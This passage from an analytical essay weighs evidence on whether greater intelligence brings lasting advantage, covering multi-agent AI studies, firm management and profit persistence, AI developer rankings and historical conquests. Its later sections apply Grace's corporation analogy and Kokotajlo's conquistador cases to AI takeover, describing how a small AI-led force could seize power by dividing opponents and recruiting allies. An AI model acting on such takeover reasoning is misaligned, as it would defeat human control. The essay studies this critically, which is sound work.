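Recent experiments with teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using software tools) broadly fit this expectation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best type of team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

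Errors also depended on the team's structure. They multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but about fourfold when a central coordinator checked the work. Adding agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing to use. That is a fair test of efficiency, but a developer with plenty of money could give every agent a full budget.

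AI teams can be worse than human ones at using their best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four AI models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member. Telling a team which member was the expert did not close the gap, whereas human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier research the paper cites. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams did worse.

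The same habit of compromise had a benefit, because a team's performance hardly suffered when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may have caused both effects. If so, different training could correct the fault, and it needn't limit later AI systems.

Brooks's problem also affects AI agents, though the evidence is less clear than it first appears. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports on teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. The number of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) used per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew. If one agent uses 100 tokens on a job and eight agents use 50 each, the use per agent halves but the total quadruples. A team of eight is therefore not necessarily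 the cheapest or the best at the job.

Teams of AI agents do well on some open-ended work. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher for creativity. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI idea was more creative than about 93 per cent of the human ones. The AI ideas were more novel and about equally useful. AI teams also beat single agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that groups of agents did better when they combined a shared goal with complementary contributions, but neither helped alone.

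Kim, Pappu and Wu's teams studied agents that mostly worked together by exchanging messages, much as people do. They did not test the larger advantage that AI systems might have, which is to build what one agent learns into every copy. That would remove much of the work of teaching and explaining, but it would also spread any mistake in what the first agent learned.

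## Whether better-run and more skilled firms stay ahead

Thousands of firms compete in public. Their accounts record how well they do, and some owners have let researchers change how their factories are run. Market share is closer to power over others than profit or productivity, because a firm can gain share only if its rivals lose it.

### What could stand for a firm's intelligence

Economists rarely have test scores for a whole company, so they use stand-ins for its intelligence. One is the skill of the staff, usually judged by their schooling. But profitable firms can afford better-qualified people, so skilled staff may be a result of success rather than its cause. A group of clever people also isn't always clever as a group. Another stand-in is research ability, judged by research spending or patents. But profits also pay for research, and a patent gives its owner a legal right to stop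 rivals from using an invention, even if it took little thought.

Management practices are probably the closest match to intelligence in a firm, because good ones involve gathering information, noticing problems and acting on them. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed a survey that scores these practices from 1 to 5. Interviewers ask managers how they track performance, set targets and decide on promotions, without telling them that their answers are being scored. American manufacturers averaged 3.33 and Indian ones 2.69.

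Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, analysed surveys of more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. Firms with higher management scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. In a typical narrowly defined American industry, a factory at the 90th percentile produces four times as much per worker as one at the 10th. Bloom and colleagues estimate that management accounts for about 30 per cent of the gap in productivity between firms, after allowing for differences in equipment and other inputs.

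That estimate comes from a model in which better practices raise output everywhere, as a better machine would. Many economists have instead thought that the best practices depend on a firm's circumstances. Promoting people by seniority usually looks foolish, for example, but it may suit some firms because it stops staff from wasting time on office politics. If most differences were of this kind, we could infer nothing about a firm's intelligence from a low score. The survey data fit the first view better, with some support for the second. It is also hard to tell from a survey whether good management made a firm rich or the firm could afford good management because it was already rich.

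### The Indian textile experiment

In *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management advice to some firms and not others. They approached 66 textile firms near Mumbai, each with 100 to 1,000 employees, and 17 agreed to take part. The 17 were all family businesses that wove cotton cloth, with about 270 employees on average. Their size and management scores were much the same as those of the firms that refused, which mostly said that they needed no help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time.

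The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to receive full help and 6 to serve as a control group. Of the firms' 28 plants, 20 took part directly, 14 from the full-help group and 6 from the control group. Consultants from a large international company spent a month in each of the 20 plants, identifying problems and recommending changes. They then spent four more months in the 14 full-help plants, helping managers carry out the recommendations.

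The 38 recommended practices were all standard in American, European and Japanese factories. They included regular maintenance, orderly storage of yarn and daily meetings about defects. Before the experiment, 93 per cent of the plants that were to receive full help wrote down defects in their cloth. Only 29 per cent looked at these records daily or sorted them by type, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

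The full help cut defects by about a third and stocks of material by about a sixth, according to Innovation Growth Lab. Output rose by 9.4 per cent relative to the control plants. Total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used) rose by 16.6 per cent, though an early version of the study had put that gain at 11 per cent. The researchers estimated the extra profit at $325,000 per plant a year. At commercial rates the advice would have cost about $250,000, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

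Many of the owners had not adopted these practices earlier because they had never heard of them or didn't believe they would help. Some saw no reason to control quality because, they said, theirs was as good as other local firms'. Competition had not forced the owners to improve, because better-run firms could not easily expand and take their customers. Every director belonged to the owning family, and Bloom and colleagues conclude that a shortage of managers' time limited how far a good firm could grow.

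*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports which practices had survived when the team returned in 2017. The table gives the average share of the 38 practices in use.

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with five months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with one month of help | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants with full help had lost 40 per cent of their improvement, or about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, half would be gone after 11 years. Consultants at one leading firm had estimated that such changes usually last about three years.

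Bloom and colleagues describe the gap between the two groups as constant, at about 20 percentage points. In the table's simple averages, it narrowed from 20 points to 14. The researchers' own estimate, which adjusts for where each plant started, fell only from 20.6 to 19.7. With so few plants, the 19.7 could be anything from about 7 to 32. It is safe to say that a gap remained, but the experiment was too small to show whether it had shrunk.

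Practices that kept the machines running or the stock in order survived best. Every plant that had started preventive maintenance or begun recording defects by type was still doing so. All seven plants that had put up written procedures for weaving took them down, and about half of those that had begun daily quality meetings stopped holding them. Plants most often dropped a practice because a new plant manager arrived. This accounted for well over half of the dropped practices in the plants that had received full help.

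The practices spread easily within a firm. By 2017 the helped firms were using 47 per cent of them in plants where no consultant had worked. But the practices hardly spread between firms, and the researchers found no control firm that had learned from a helped one.

It is much less clear whether the helped firms got ahead of their rivals. In 2017 they had about 50 per cent more looms per worker than the control firms, relative to where they had started. The researchers infer from this that each worker produced about 35 per cent more, though they could not measure output directly. Despite this large and lasting gain in productivity, the firms were not clearly any bigger. Between 2008 and 2011 they went from 20 plants to 23, while the control firms stayed at 8. By 2017 the helped firms were back to 20 and the control firms had 10. Some closures had nothing to do with performance. One owner,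 for example, died without a male heir, and his widow sold the site for housing. Results may differ elsewhere, since Colombian makers of car parts each took on between 6 and 15 more workers after similar advice in groups.

The experiment is strong evidence that better management raises productivity. It is weaker evidence that intelligence in the usual sense does so, because the consultants did not make the managers any cleverer. They brought know-how that other people had worked out over a century, and ordinary managers could use it within months. The second explanation, shared knowledge, fits this better than the first. The gain also faded when the people who had learned the practices left.

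### How long high profits last

In *Profits in the Long Run*, the economist Dennis Mueller found lasting differences in profit among the 1,000 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and 1972. In theory, competition should remove such differences, because rivals copy a highly profitable firm's products and undercut its prices until its advantage is gone. The firms whose profits stayed high had large market shares and sold products that customers saw as different from the alternatives.

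Mueller's method separates a lucky year from a lasting advantage. Let x be a firm's profit rate in a given year, as a percentage above or below the norm for the whole economy. The method fits each firm's history to

x(this year) = α + λ · x(last year) + chance

where λ measures how much of a temporary gain or loss carries over into the next year. If λ is 0.34, about a third of it is left after one year and only 4 per cent after three. But profits don't then return to the norm unless α is zero. They settle at α / (1 − λ), so a firm with λ = 0.34 and α = 23 ends up about 35 per cent above it.

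*Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* (Gschwandtner, 2004) applied the method to 85 firms that survived from 1950 to 1999 and 72 that disappeared during that period, all of which were among America's 500 largest manufacturers. The table divides each group into thirds by profits in the first three years and shows the level at which the method predicts each third's profits will settle.

| Profits at the start | Survivors | Firms that disappeared |
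|---|---|---|
| Highest third | from 47% above the norm to 35% above | from 45% above to 9% above |
| Middle third | hardly changed | from 5% below to 19% below |
| Lowest third | from 30% below to 14% below | from 37% below to 41% below |

Among the firms that survived, the most profitable kept three-quarters of their advantage for half a century, but among those that disappeared, the most profitable kept only a fifth. The table understates how many disappeared. More than 300 of the original 500 or so firms had gone by 1999, and most of those had records too short or too erratic to use. If all the original firms had behaved like the ones in the table, the most profitable would have settled about 19 per cent above the norm on average, which is still a real advantage but well under half of what they started with.

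Very high performance is harder to keep up. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years, and found that only a very small minority achieved superior performance and that it very rarely lasted long. This is compatible with Mueller's findings, because a firm can stay somewhat above average for decades without ever being exceptional. Wiggins and Ruefli's later paper, *Schumpeter's ghost*, found that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain over time. Gschwandtner's results also suggest this, since the average λ among survivors was 0.34, compared with 0.49 in Mueller's earlier data.

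Neither Mueller nor Wiggins and Ruefli measured how well firms think. The nearest attempt is *Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources*, which distinguishes things that earn money directly, such as brands and patents, from abilities that help a firm obtain more of them, such as planning and forecasting. Its model draws on 4,000 American firms over three decades, according to INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018). When the model includes both kinds of resource, the estimated advantage lasts 18 years on average, compared with about five in earlier estimates. If that is right, good judgement helps a firm replace each advantage as it wears out. But the figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the model counts skill at buying other companies as one of the abilities, which requires money as well as judgement.

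### How long companies last

Most listed companies disappear within a couple of decades. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 and found that a company's chance of disappearing in the next year hardly depends on its age. The share of companies still alive after t years therefore follows the same curve as the odds of survival for a typical mammal species, e^(−λt), where λ is now the yearly death rate. Half of the companies are gone after ln 2 / λ years, or about 12 years if λ is 0.058, the study's estimate after allowing for companies still alive when it ended. Other ways of handling the data give shorter half-lives, and Daepp and colleagues put the typical half-life at about a decade. At that rate, one company in 32 lasts fifty years and about one in a thousand lasts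 a century.

Among firms on the stock market, older ones do not die less often than younger ones. We would expect them to if firms grew steadily wiser with experience and that wisdom protected them. Experience may still help, but old firms may also become rigid, and the two effects could cancel out.

"Death" is a misleading word for many of these disappearances, though. Mergers and takeovers account for 45 per cent of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. The figures count a company as dead whether it was a very capable young firm that sold itself to a much larger one for a high price or a failing firm that a rival bought for its buildings.

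### Superstar firms

A few very large companies, which economists call superstar firms, take a growing share of sales in many industries. Some economists think these firms grew because they are more productive than their rivals, and others blame weak antitrust enforcement. If weak enforcement is the cause, the leading firms should also have become harder to displace.

Frank and Gao (2025), in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, tracked listed American firms from 1971 to 2022. The largest fifth became bigger and more profitable relative to the typical firm. But about 30 per cent of them exited within five years, a share that was about the same in recent decades as in earlier ones. That implies a half-life of just under ten years, roughly what Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies in general. Size seems to have given little protection against disappearing, though large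 firms that disappear have often merged with another firm. High profits were less persistent than size.

So the advantage of being at the top can grow while the firms at the top keep changing. Frank and Gao attribute the growing advantage mainly to falling interest rates, which helped large firms more than small ones, and to cuts in running costs that smaller firms couldn't match. Cutting costs may take good management, but firms can borrow cheaply because of their position. Frank and Gao also find that far fewer new firms have joined the stock market since 2000, so the leaders may face less of a challenge in future than their past turnover suggests.

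### What protects a lead

Scale often protects a leader even from a cleverer rival. Suppose a program costs $100 million to develop and has 10 million customers, so each customer has to cover $10 of the cost. A more talented team develops an equally good program for $40 million but has only a million customers, so each has to cover $40. The more talented team has to charge more, so it can't attract the customers it needs to lower its price.

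Network effects work in a similar way. People join a messaging service because their friends already use it, so an excellent new service with no users is nearly useless to them. A patent keeps rivals out by law, usually for twenty years. The original lead may have come from intelligence in all these cases, but an owner of average ability can often keep profiting from it.

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't easily write down, is more closely tied to minds. It helps explain why the Indian practices reached a firm's other plants but not its competitors. When people leave a firm, they take this knowledge with them. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, founded a semiconductor company in California and hired outstanding young scientists. Eight of them found him impossible to work for and left in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley's company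 never made a successful product, and two of the eight later founded Intel.

New technology can make a firm's lead worthless even when the firm saw it coming. Kodak's staff were intelligent enough to invent the replacement for film, and one of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975. But the company earned its money from film, so its managers had good reasons, for many years, to protect that business. Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

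Intelligence therefore helps a firm find an advantage, but it also helps rivals copy that advantage or get around it. Other animals couldn't copy humans, as Hanson pointed out. This difference is probably the main reason a lead in business lasts for years or decades, while the human lead over large animals has lasted for tens of thousands of years.

### Leads among AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have some of the most talented staff anywhere, but their leads last a very short time. In autumn 2026 the top place on the main capability indexes, which combine the results of many tests, changed hands within weeks. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put a Google model first on the company's index on 28 October. By 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on that index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and a newer Google model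 was third.

On a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, five points above OpenAI's previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was a lead of about four months. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leaders. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a customer a dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year's time. Some of that drop comes from the leaders' own improvements rather than from rivals catching up, but either way no developer can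 rely for long on income from a model it has already built.

These rankings cover only models that the public or selected customers can use. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true order could be different and the gaps between them larger. The group at the front has changed much less than the order within it, because staying there takes more computing power than most companies can pay for. Being near the top doesn't guarantee a profit, either. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same three months, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026).

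### Firms that adopt AI

Firms that use AI systems might gain a more lasting advantage than the firms that build them. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, the economist Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using census surveys from 2017 and 2021. At first, adopting AI made factories, especially older ones, less productive and less profitable. About a third of the losses at older factories arose because they had abandoned structured management practices like those the Indian firms were learning. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, but this result covers only factories that survived, so it may overstate the benefit of adopting early.

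That research mostly concerns older AI systems. For newer tools, the best evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If every firm can buy the same tools, each may write far more code without taking customers from the others. A firm could still gain lasting market share by using the tools better than its rivals, but they are too new for anyone to have measured that.

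### Why corporations haven't taken over

Large corporations can already do far more than any individual, which makes them a possible test of what happens when a more capable kind of agent appears. Katja Grace of AI Impacts takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, such as the highest possible revenue, that differ from what people in general want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. Given their greater abilities, the argument implies that corporations should gradually gain control of the future. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, since most people regard corporations as a source of serious but manageable problems.

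She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, who can hold them back, that they may not be intelligent enough to take over, and that they may be too divided to pursue one goal consistently. She answers that anyone who relies on one of these differences has to include it in the argument about AI, which then no longer rests on superior ability alone.

That is a fair demand, but the first reply meets it fairly well. A chief executive who planned to seize a country would need thousands of employees to go along, and any of them could resign or call the police. A company staffed by copies of one AI system might have no employees who would do either. The second reply is also somewhat persuasive, because large companies make obvious mistakes.

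A further problem with the comparison is that a corporation seeking more power mostly faces governments, courts, trade unions and other corporations, which are also large groups with capable people in them. It rarely faces a lone individual, and when it does, it usually wins. The record of corporations is therefore little evidence about a contest between unequal minds. It does suggest that others of similar ability can keep very capable agents in check by opposing them. This depends on who the opponents are, as the East India Company showed when it came to rule much of India.

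## How small forces conquered large empires

Small European forces had taken over much larger societies before the East India Company did. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire in the Andes, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues from these cases that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with technology and strategic skill only somewhat better than its opponents'. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they were invading, and often fought each other.

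Kokotajlo was answering the view that nobody could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He had heard versions of this from Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If this were right, an AI system that started in one laboratory would need an almost godlike advantage to take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest instead as a way of getting people to obey you. A conqueror defeats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next. If each victory triples the army, a force of 500 grows to more than 120,000 after five victories.

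### Four conquests

Cortés reached Mexico in spring 1519 with about 500 men, some fifteen horses and a few cannons. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec Empire from the island city of Tenochtitlan, had many resentful subjects and neighbours. One neighbour, the state of Tlaxcala, fought Cortés briefly and then became his most important ally. He entered Tenochtitlan that November. The next spring a Spanish force of about 900 landed to arrest him because he had sailed without permission. He defeated it with fewer than 300 Spaniards and took most of the survivors into his army. The Mexica then drove him out of their city, killing at least 400 Spaniards and a thousand Tlaxcalans during the retreat. He came back in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards, thirteen small warships and between 50,000 and 200,000 native allies. Tenochtitlan fell in August after an eleven-week siege.

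Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huáscar and had 80,000 troops camped nearby, according to PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*. He came to the meeting with a largely unarmed retinue. The Spaniards ambushed it, killed thousands of people and took him prisoner. They gave orders through him for several months, then executed him and occupied the capital, Cuzco, with the help of his enemies. In 1536 their puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. A small Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

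Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He captured Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510, lost it within months and retook it the same year. In 1511 he took Malacca, on the main sea route between India and China, and in 1515 he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. His opponents had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

In 1757, Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 East India Company troops, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah. Much of the Bengali army never fought, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back in return for the throne. Local bankers supported the plot. The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. After another victory in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect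 Bengal's taxes, which paid for a far larger army.

### Disease

People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or several other diseases that Europeans carried. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* lists smallpox among the causes of the Aztec collapse. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, went further in a reply to Kokotajlo, arguing that disease was the main reason the Aztecs and Incas fell and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. If he is right, we can learn about pandemics from the conquests, but little about small advantages in skill.

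Kokotajlo answered that even after terrible losses, the local people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. If a society starts out 10,000 times the size of an invading force and disease kills nine-tenths of it, the force must still conquer a society 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that losing nine-tenths of its people also makes a country weaker for its size, because its chain of command breaks down and the survivors may be too sick to fight or plant crops.

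The dates in Mexico partly support Kokotajlo. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, so it can't explain how he won over Tlaxcala or reached the capital. The often-quoted loss of 90 per cent of the population also took decades and several epidemics. But Kokotajlo goes too far in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, which records his conclusions from reading a long nineteenth-century history. He gives Cortés a better than 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, partly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it struck.

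Cortés probably did not rule Mexico in those months. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) traces the claim that he did to his letters to the king of Spain, in which he had to justify an illegal expedition. Cortés claimed to have arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, a week after arriving. Yet he sent no news of the arrest to anyone at the time, and his men depended on the city for all their food. Townsend thinks the Spaniards were guests until about April 1520, when they seized Moctezuma because the rival Spanish force had landed.

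Kokotajlo also notes that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that the Black Death did not let small bands of outsiders take over Europe. The comparison with Europe is weak because many Spaniards were immune to smallpox, having survived it as children, whereas no rival army was immune to the Black Death. Even deaths among his allies could help Cortés. When smallpox killed Maxixcatl, one of Tlaxcala's rulers, Cortés, who a year earlier had been a stranger fighting the Tlaxcalans, confirmed Maxixcatl's young son as his successor.

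Small forces won at Goa, Malacca and Plassey without the help of disease. But Albuquerque gained ports rather than empires, and the East India Company needed about a century to extend its control across India. Epidemics may be one reason the Spanish conquests were so much faster and more complete.

### Allies and civil war

Spaniards made up less than 2 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Tlaxcala had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, who surrounded its territory and had been at war with it on and off for generations. Dyck (2024) reports in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often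 proposed these alliances and the phrase makes the Spaniards sound as if they were in charge.

*Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (Pringle, 2010) describes a study of 258 skeletons from Peru, dating from around the time of the conquest. Maces, clubs and other Inca weapons probably caused many of the injuries. World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* suggests that native communities allied with the Spaniards may have used these weapons, though the Spaniards could also have borrowed them.

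The civil war gave Pizarro many potential allies. Huáscar's supporters hated Atahualpa, and so did the Cañari, a people from what is now Ecuador, who sent thousands of warriors to help a Spanish captain conquer the north. The Incas were also a small minority in their own empire. Lakeman (2025) estimates in *Conquest of the Incas* that about 100,000 Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people. Pizarro therefore only had to replace a ruling group of about 1 per cent of the population, which had just split in two. If he had come a few years earlier, he might have faced a united empire.

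Townsend argues that Spanish weapons and ships explain why so many people joined a few hundred strangers and stayed with them. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. Later, when the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, many of his allies left. They returned after another ship arrived with powder and crossbows. These events fit Kokotajlo's description of conquest as a series of victories that bring in allies, and they show that a defeat could quickly drive those allies away.

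Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the quarrelling Spaniards off against each other. The Mexica seem to have tried. Most accounts say that Moctezuma's messengers told Cortés about the rival Spanish force, so the Mexica knew of the split before he did, and they rebelled soon afterwards. But beating one group of Spaniards did not stop others from coming. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, while the Mexica had no means of attacking Spain. An outsider with a secure base overseas can lose and try again, which a city under siege cannot do. The Spaniards owed this advantage to their position as much as to their skill.

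### Steel, horses and ships

Guns mattered less than most people imagine. Restall, quoted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), explains that the Spaniards had few firearms and that humid weather often made the powder useless. He thinks the steel sword was more useful than a horse, a gun and a war dog combined, because its owner could fight for hours and suffer only light wounds. Kokotajlo ranks horses first, then steel armour, then steel weapons. Skeletons from an Inca cemetery in Peru don't support Restall's view of the sword, since Bower, in *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence*, reports wounds from guns and lances but no sword cuts. But one cemetery can't settle the question, especially as native weapons probably caused many of the injuries.

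The Spaniards had an enormous advantage on open ground. Townsend describes a campaign in which Cortés fought for several weeks before losing a single Spaniard. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. But this advantage shrank in narrow places. Native fighters killed more than forty Spaniards in each of two ambushes in gorges. At Tenochtitlan, a city of canals and causeways, Cortés needed his warships to control the lake.

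Restall believes that Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of three things had been missing: disease, divisions among native peoples, or steel. If he is right, we can't say what percentage of the victory each one caused. Removing any one of them would have lost most of the victory, so the percentages would add up to far more than 100.

Albuquerque owed more to his ships. Monsoon winds blow across the Indian Ocean from the southwest for about half the year and from the northeast for the rest. Merchants therefore sailed at predictable times, and much of their trade passed through a few narrow straits. A small fleet with good cannons could tax or block that trade from a handful of fortified ports. It didn't have to defeat the large land armies of India or Persia, whose rulers got most of their income from farmland.

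### Whether strategic skill means intelligence

Kokotajlo doesn't think that technology explains everything. He imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He suggests that they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning. But the thought experiment doesn't isolate cunning, because the warriors would also have lacked ships from Spain, and their neighbours might have been less willing to follow an old rival than a newcomer.

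Kokotajlo attributes the commanders' cunning to experience, because he thinks it would be too great a coincidence for so many exceptional commanders to be born in one small region at one time. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. Pizarro talked to Cortés before setting out for Peru, whereas Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés or of what had happened to Moctezuma. Adam Herring, a specialist at Southern Methodist University in Texas, thinks the Incas were overconfident because they didn't understand what horses and metal weapons could do. A very intelligent ruler could have suffered just as badly from that lack of information.

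Townsend argues that the Spaniards' technological lead had nothing to do with greater intelligence. She draws on the scientist Jared Diamond, who traces that lead to the wild plants available in each region. People in the Middle East could domesticate protein-rich wheat and peas early, while people in Mexico needed thousands of years to turn a nearly useless wild grass into maize. Settled farming therefore began later in Mexico, which left less time for the inventions that tend to follow it.

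The Mexica also behaved intelligently throughout the war. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517, when a Spanish ship first appeared, and had painters record the number of men, horses and boats. His messengers followed Cortés from town to town. Mexica warriors made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire. When they captured a cannon they couldn't use, they sank it in the lake so that the Spaniards couldn't recover it. But these efforts didn't show Moctezuma where the strangers came from or how many more would follow. He consulted priests and scholars from across his empire, but their books had nothing about Spain. By then, printed reports about the Americas had been circulating in Europe for years.

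Cortés's speed in learning about Mexico looks more like intelligence. He arrived knowing almost nothing about the country and soon worked out who resented the Mexica and why. But he learned much of this from people who already understood Mexico, above all Malintzin, an enslaved young woman who became his interpreter.

Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI system the same benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. That may be true, but his cases don't test it, because none of them involves a cleverer party with less experience defeating a more experienced one. Moctezuma's career suggests that intelligence is a poor substitute for missing information when there is little time to gather it. AI systems learn from written accounts of these and many other conquests, so they might not lack information. But their human opponents can read the same accounts, which Atahualpa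 could not do.

Kokotajlo's answer to Grace and Christiano is better supported. A conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined if it can divide them and recruit some of them. His evidence supports this whether the conquerors' advantage came from intelligence, experience, weapons or immunity.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few lucky winners from a long list of failures. He argues that Mexico and Peru had the two biggest empires in the Americas and both fell, and that the Portuguese had no comparable ocean where they could have failed. Restall says that more expeditions failed than succeeded. The table gives some examples.

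| Expedition | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese ships in southern China | 1521–22 | Chinese fleets defeated them twice |
| Ayllón in southeastern North America | 1526 | About 600 settlers went and about 150 returned |
| Narváez in Florida | 1528 | Of 300 men who marched inland, four reached Mexico |
| The Welsers, German bankers, in Venezuela | 1528–56 | They lost control of the colony |
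| Alvarado in the northern Inca lands | 1534–35 | Many people froze to death in the Andes, and other Spaniards had got there first |
| De Soto in North America | 1539–43 | About half of 600 men survived, and they found no empire |

Cortés defeated the commander Narváez in 1520. Albuquerque failed too, in his 1513 attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. Kokotajlo considers Albuquerque's plan complete in that same year.

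Kokotajlo is right that luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the two conquests. If each attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of success, luck could easily have produced two conquests in forty attempts, but the chance of two successes in only two attempts is 1 in 400. The number of real attempts was probably much closer to two, because most of the failed expeditions in the Americas never reached an empire they could conquer. Still, the failures show that similar men with similar weapons often achieved nothing.

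The Spaniards did best against large, centralised empires. In Mexico and Peru they could capture a ruler or a capital, take over the existing tribute system and leave local lords to collect the tribute. The Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala had many small states, so the Spaniards could not conquer them all with a single victory. Spanish forces failed repeatedly in Yucatán before they gained a firm hold there in the 1540s, and the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. Further north, native people destroyed a Spanish settlement near the James River in Virginia after 1570. According to The New York Review of Books, Philip II then gave up exploring that coast. The conquerors gained the most where they could step into an office that people already obeyed, which fits the explanation that their power came from position.

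Local conditions mattered elsewhere too. According to University of Oregon lecture notes, Europeans hardly entered the interior of Africa before the nineteenth century. One reason was that malaria and yellow fever killed the newcomers. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine. By 1757 the empire had broken into rival provinces, and Clive could deal with them one at a time. Japan kept its independence when Western warships arrived in the 1850s, partly because its leaders knew what had happened to China.

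### Who kept the gains

The conquests lasted a long time, but mostly not for the people who had led them.

| Conquest | What happened to its leader | How long the gains lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1521 | Cortés lost the governorship within about five years, though he died rich | Spain ruled for 300 years, until 1821 |
| Peru, 1533 | Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541 | Spain ruled for about 290 years, until 1824 |
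| Indian Ocean ports, 1510–15 | The king replaced Albuquerque in 1515, and he died that year | Portugal held Hormuz for 107 years, Malacca for 130 and Goa for 451 |
| Bengal, 1757 | Parliament investigated Clive's fortune, though he kept it | The Company ruled until 1858 and the British Crown until 1947 |

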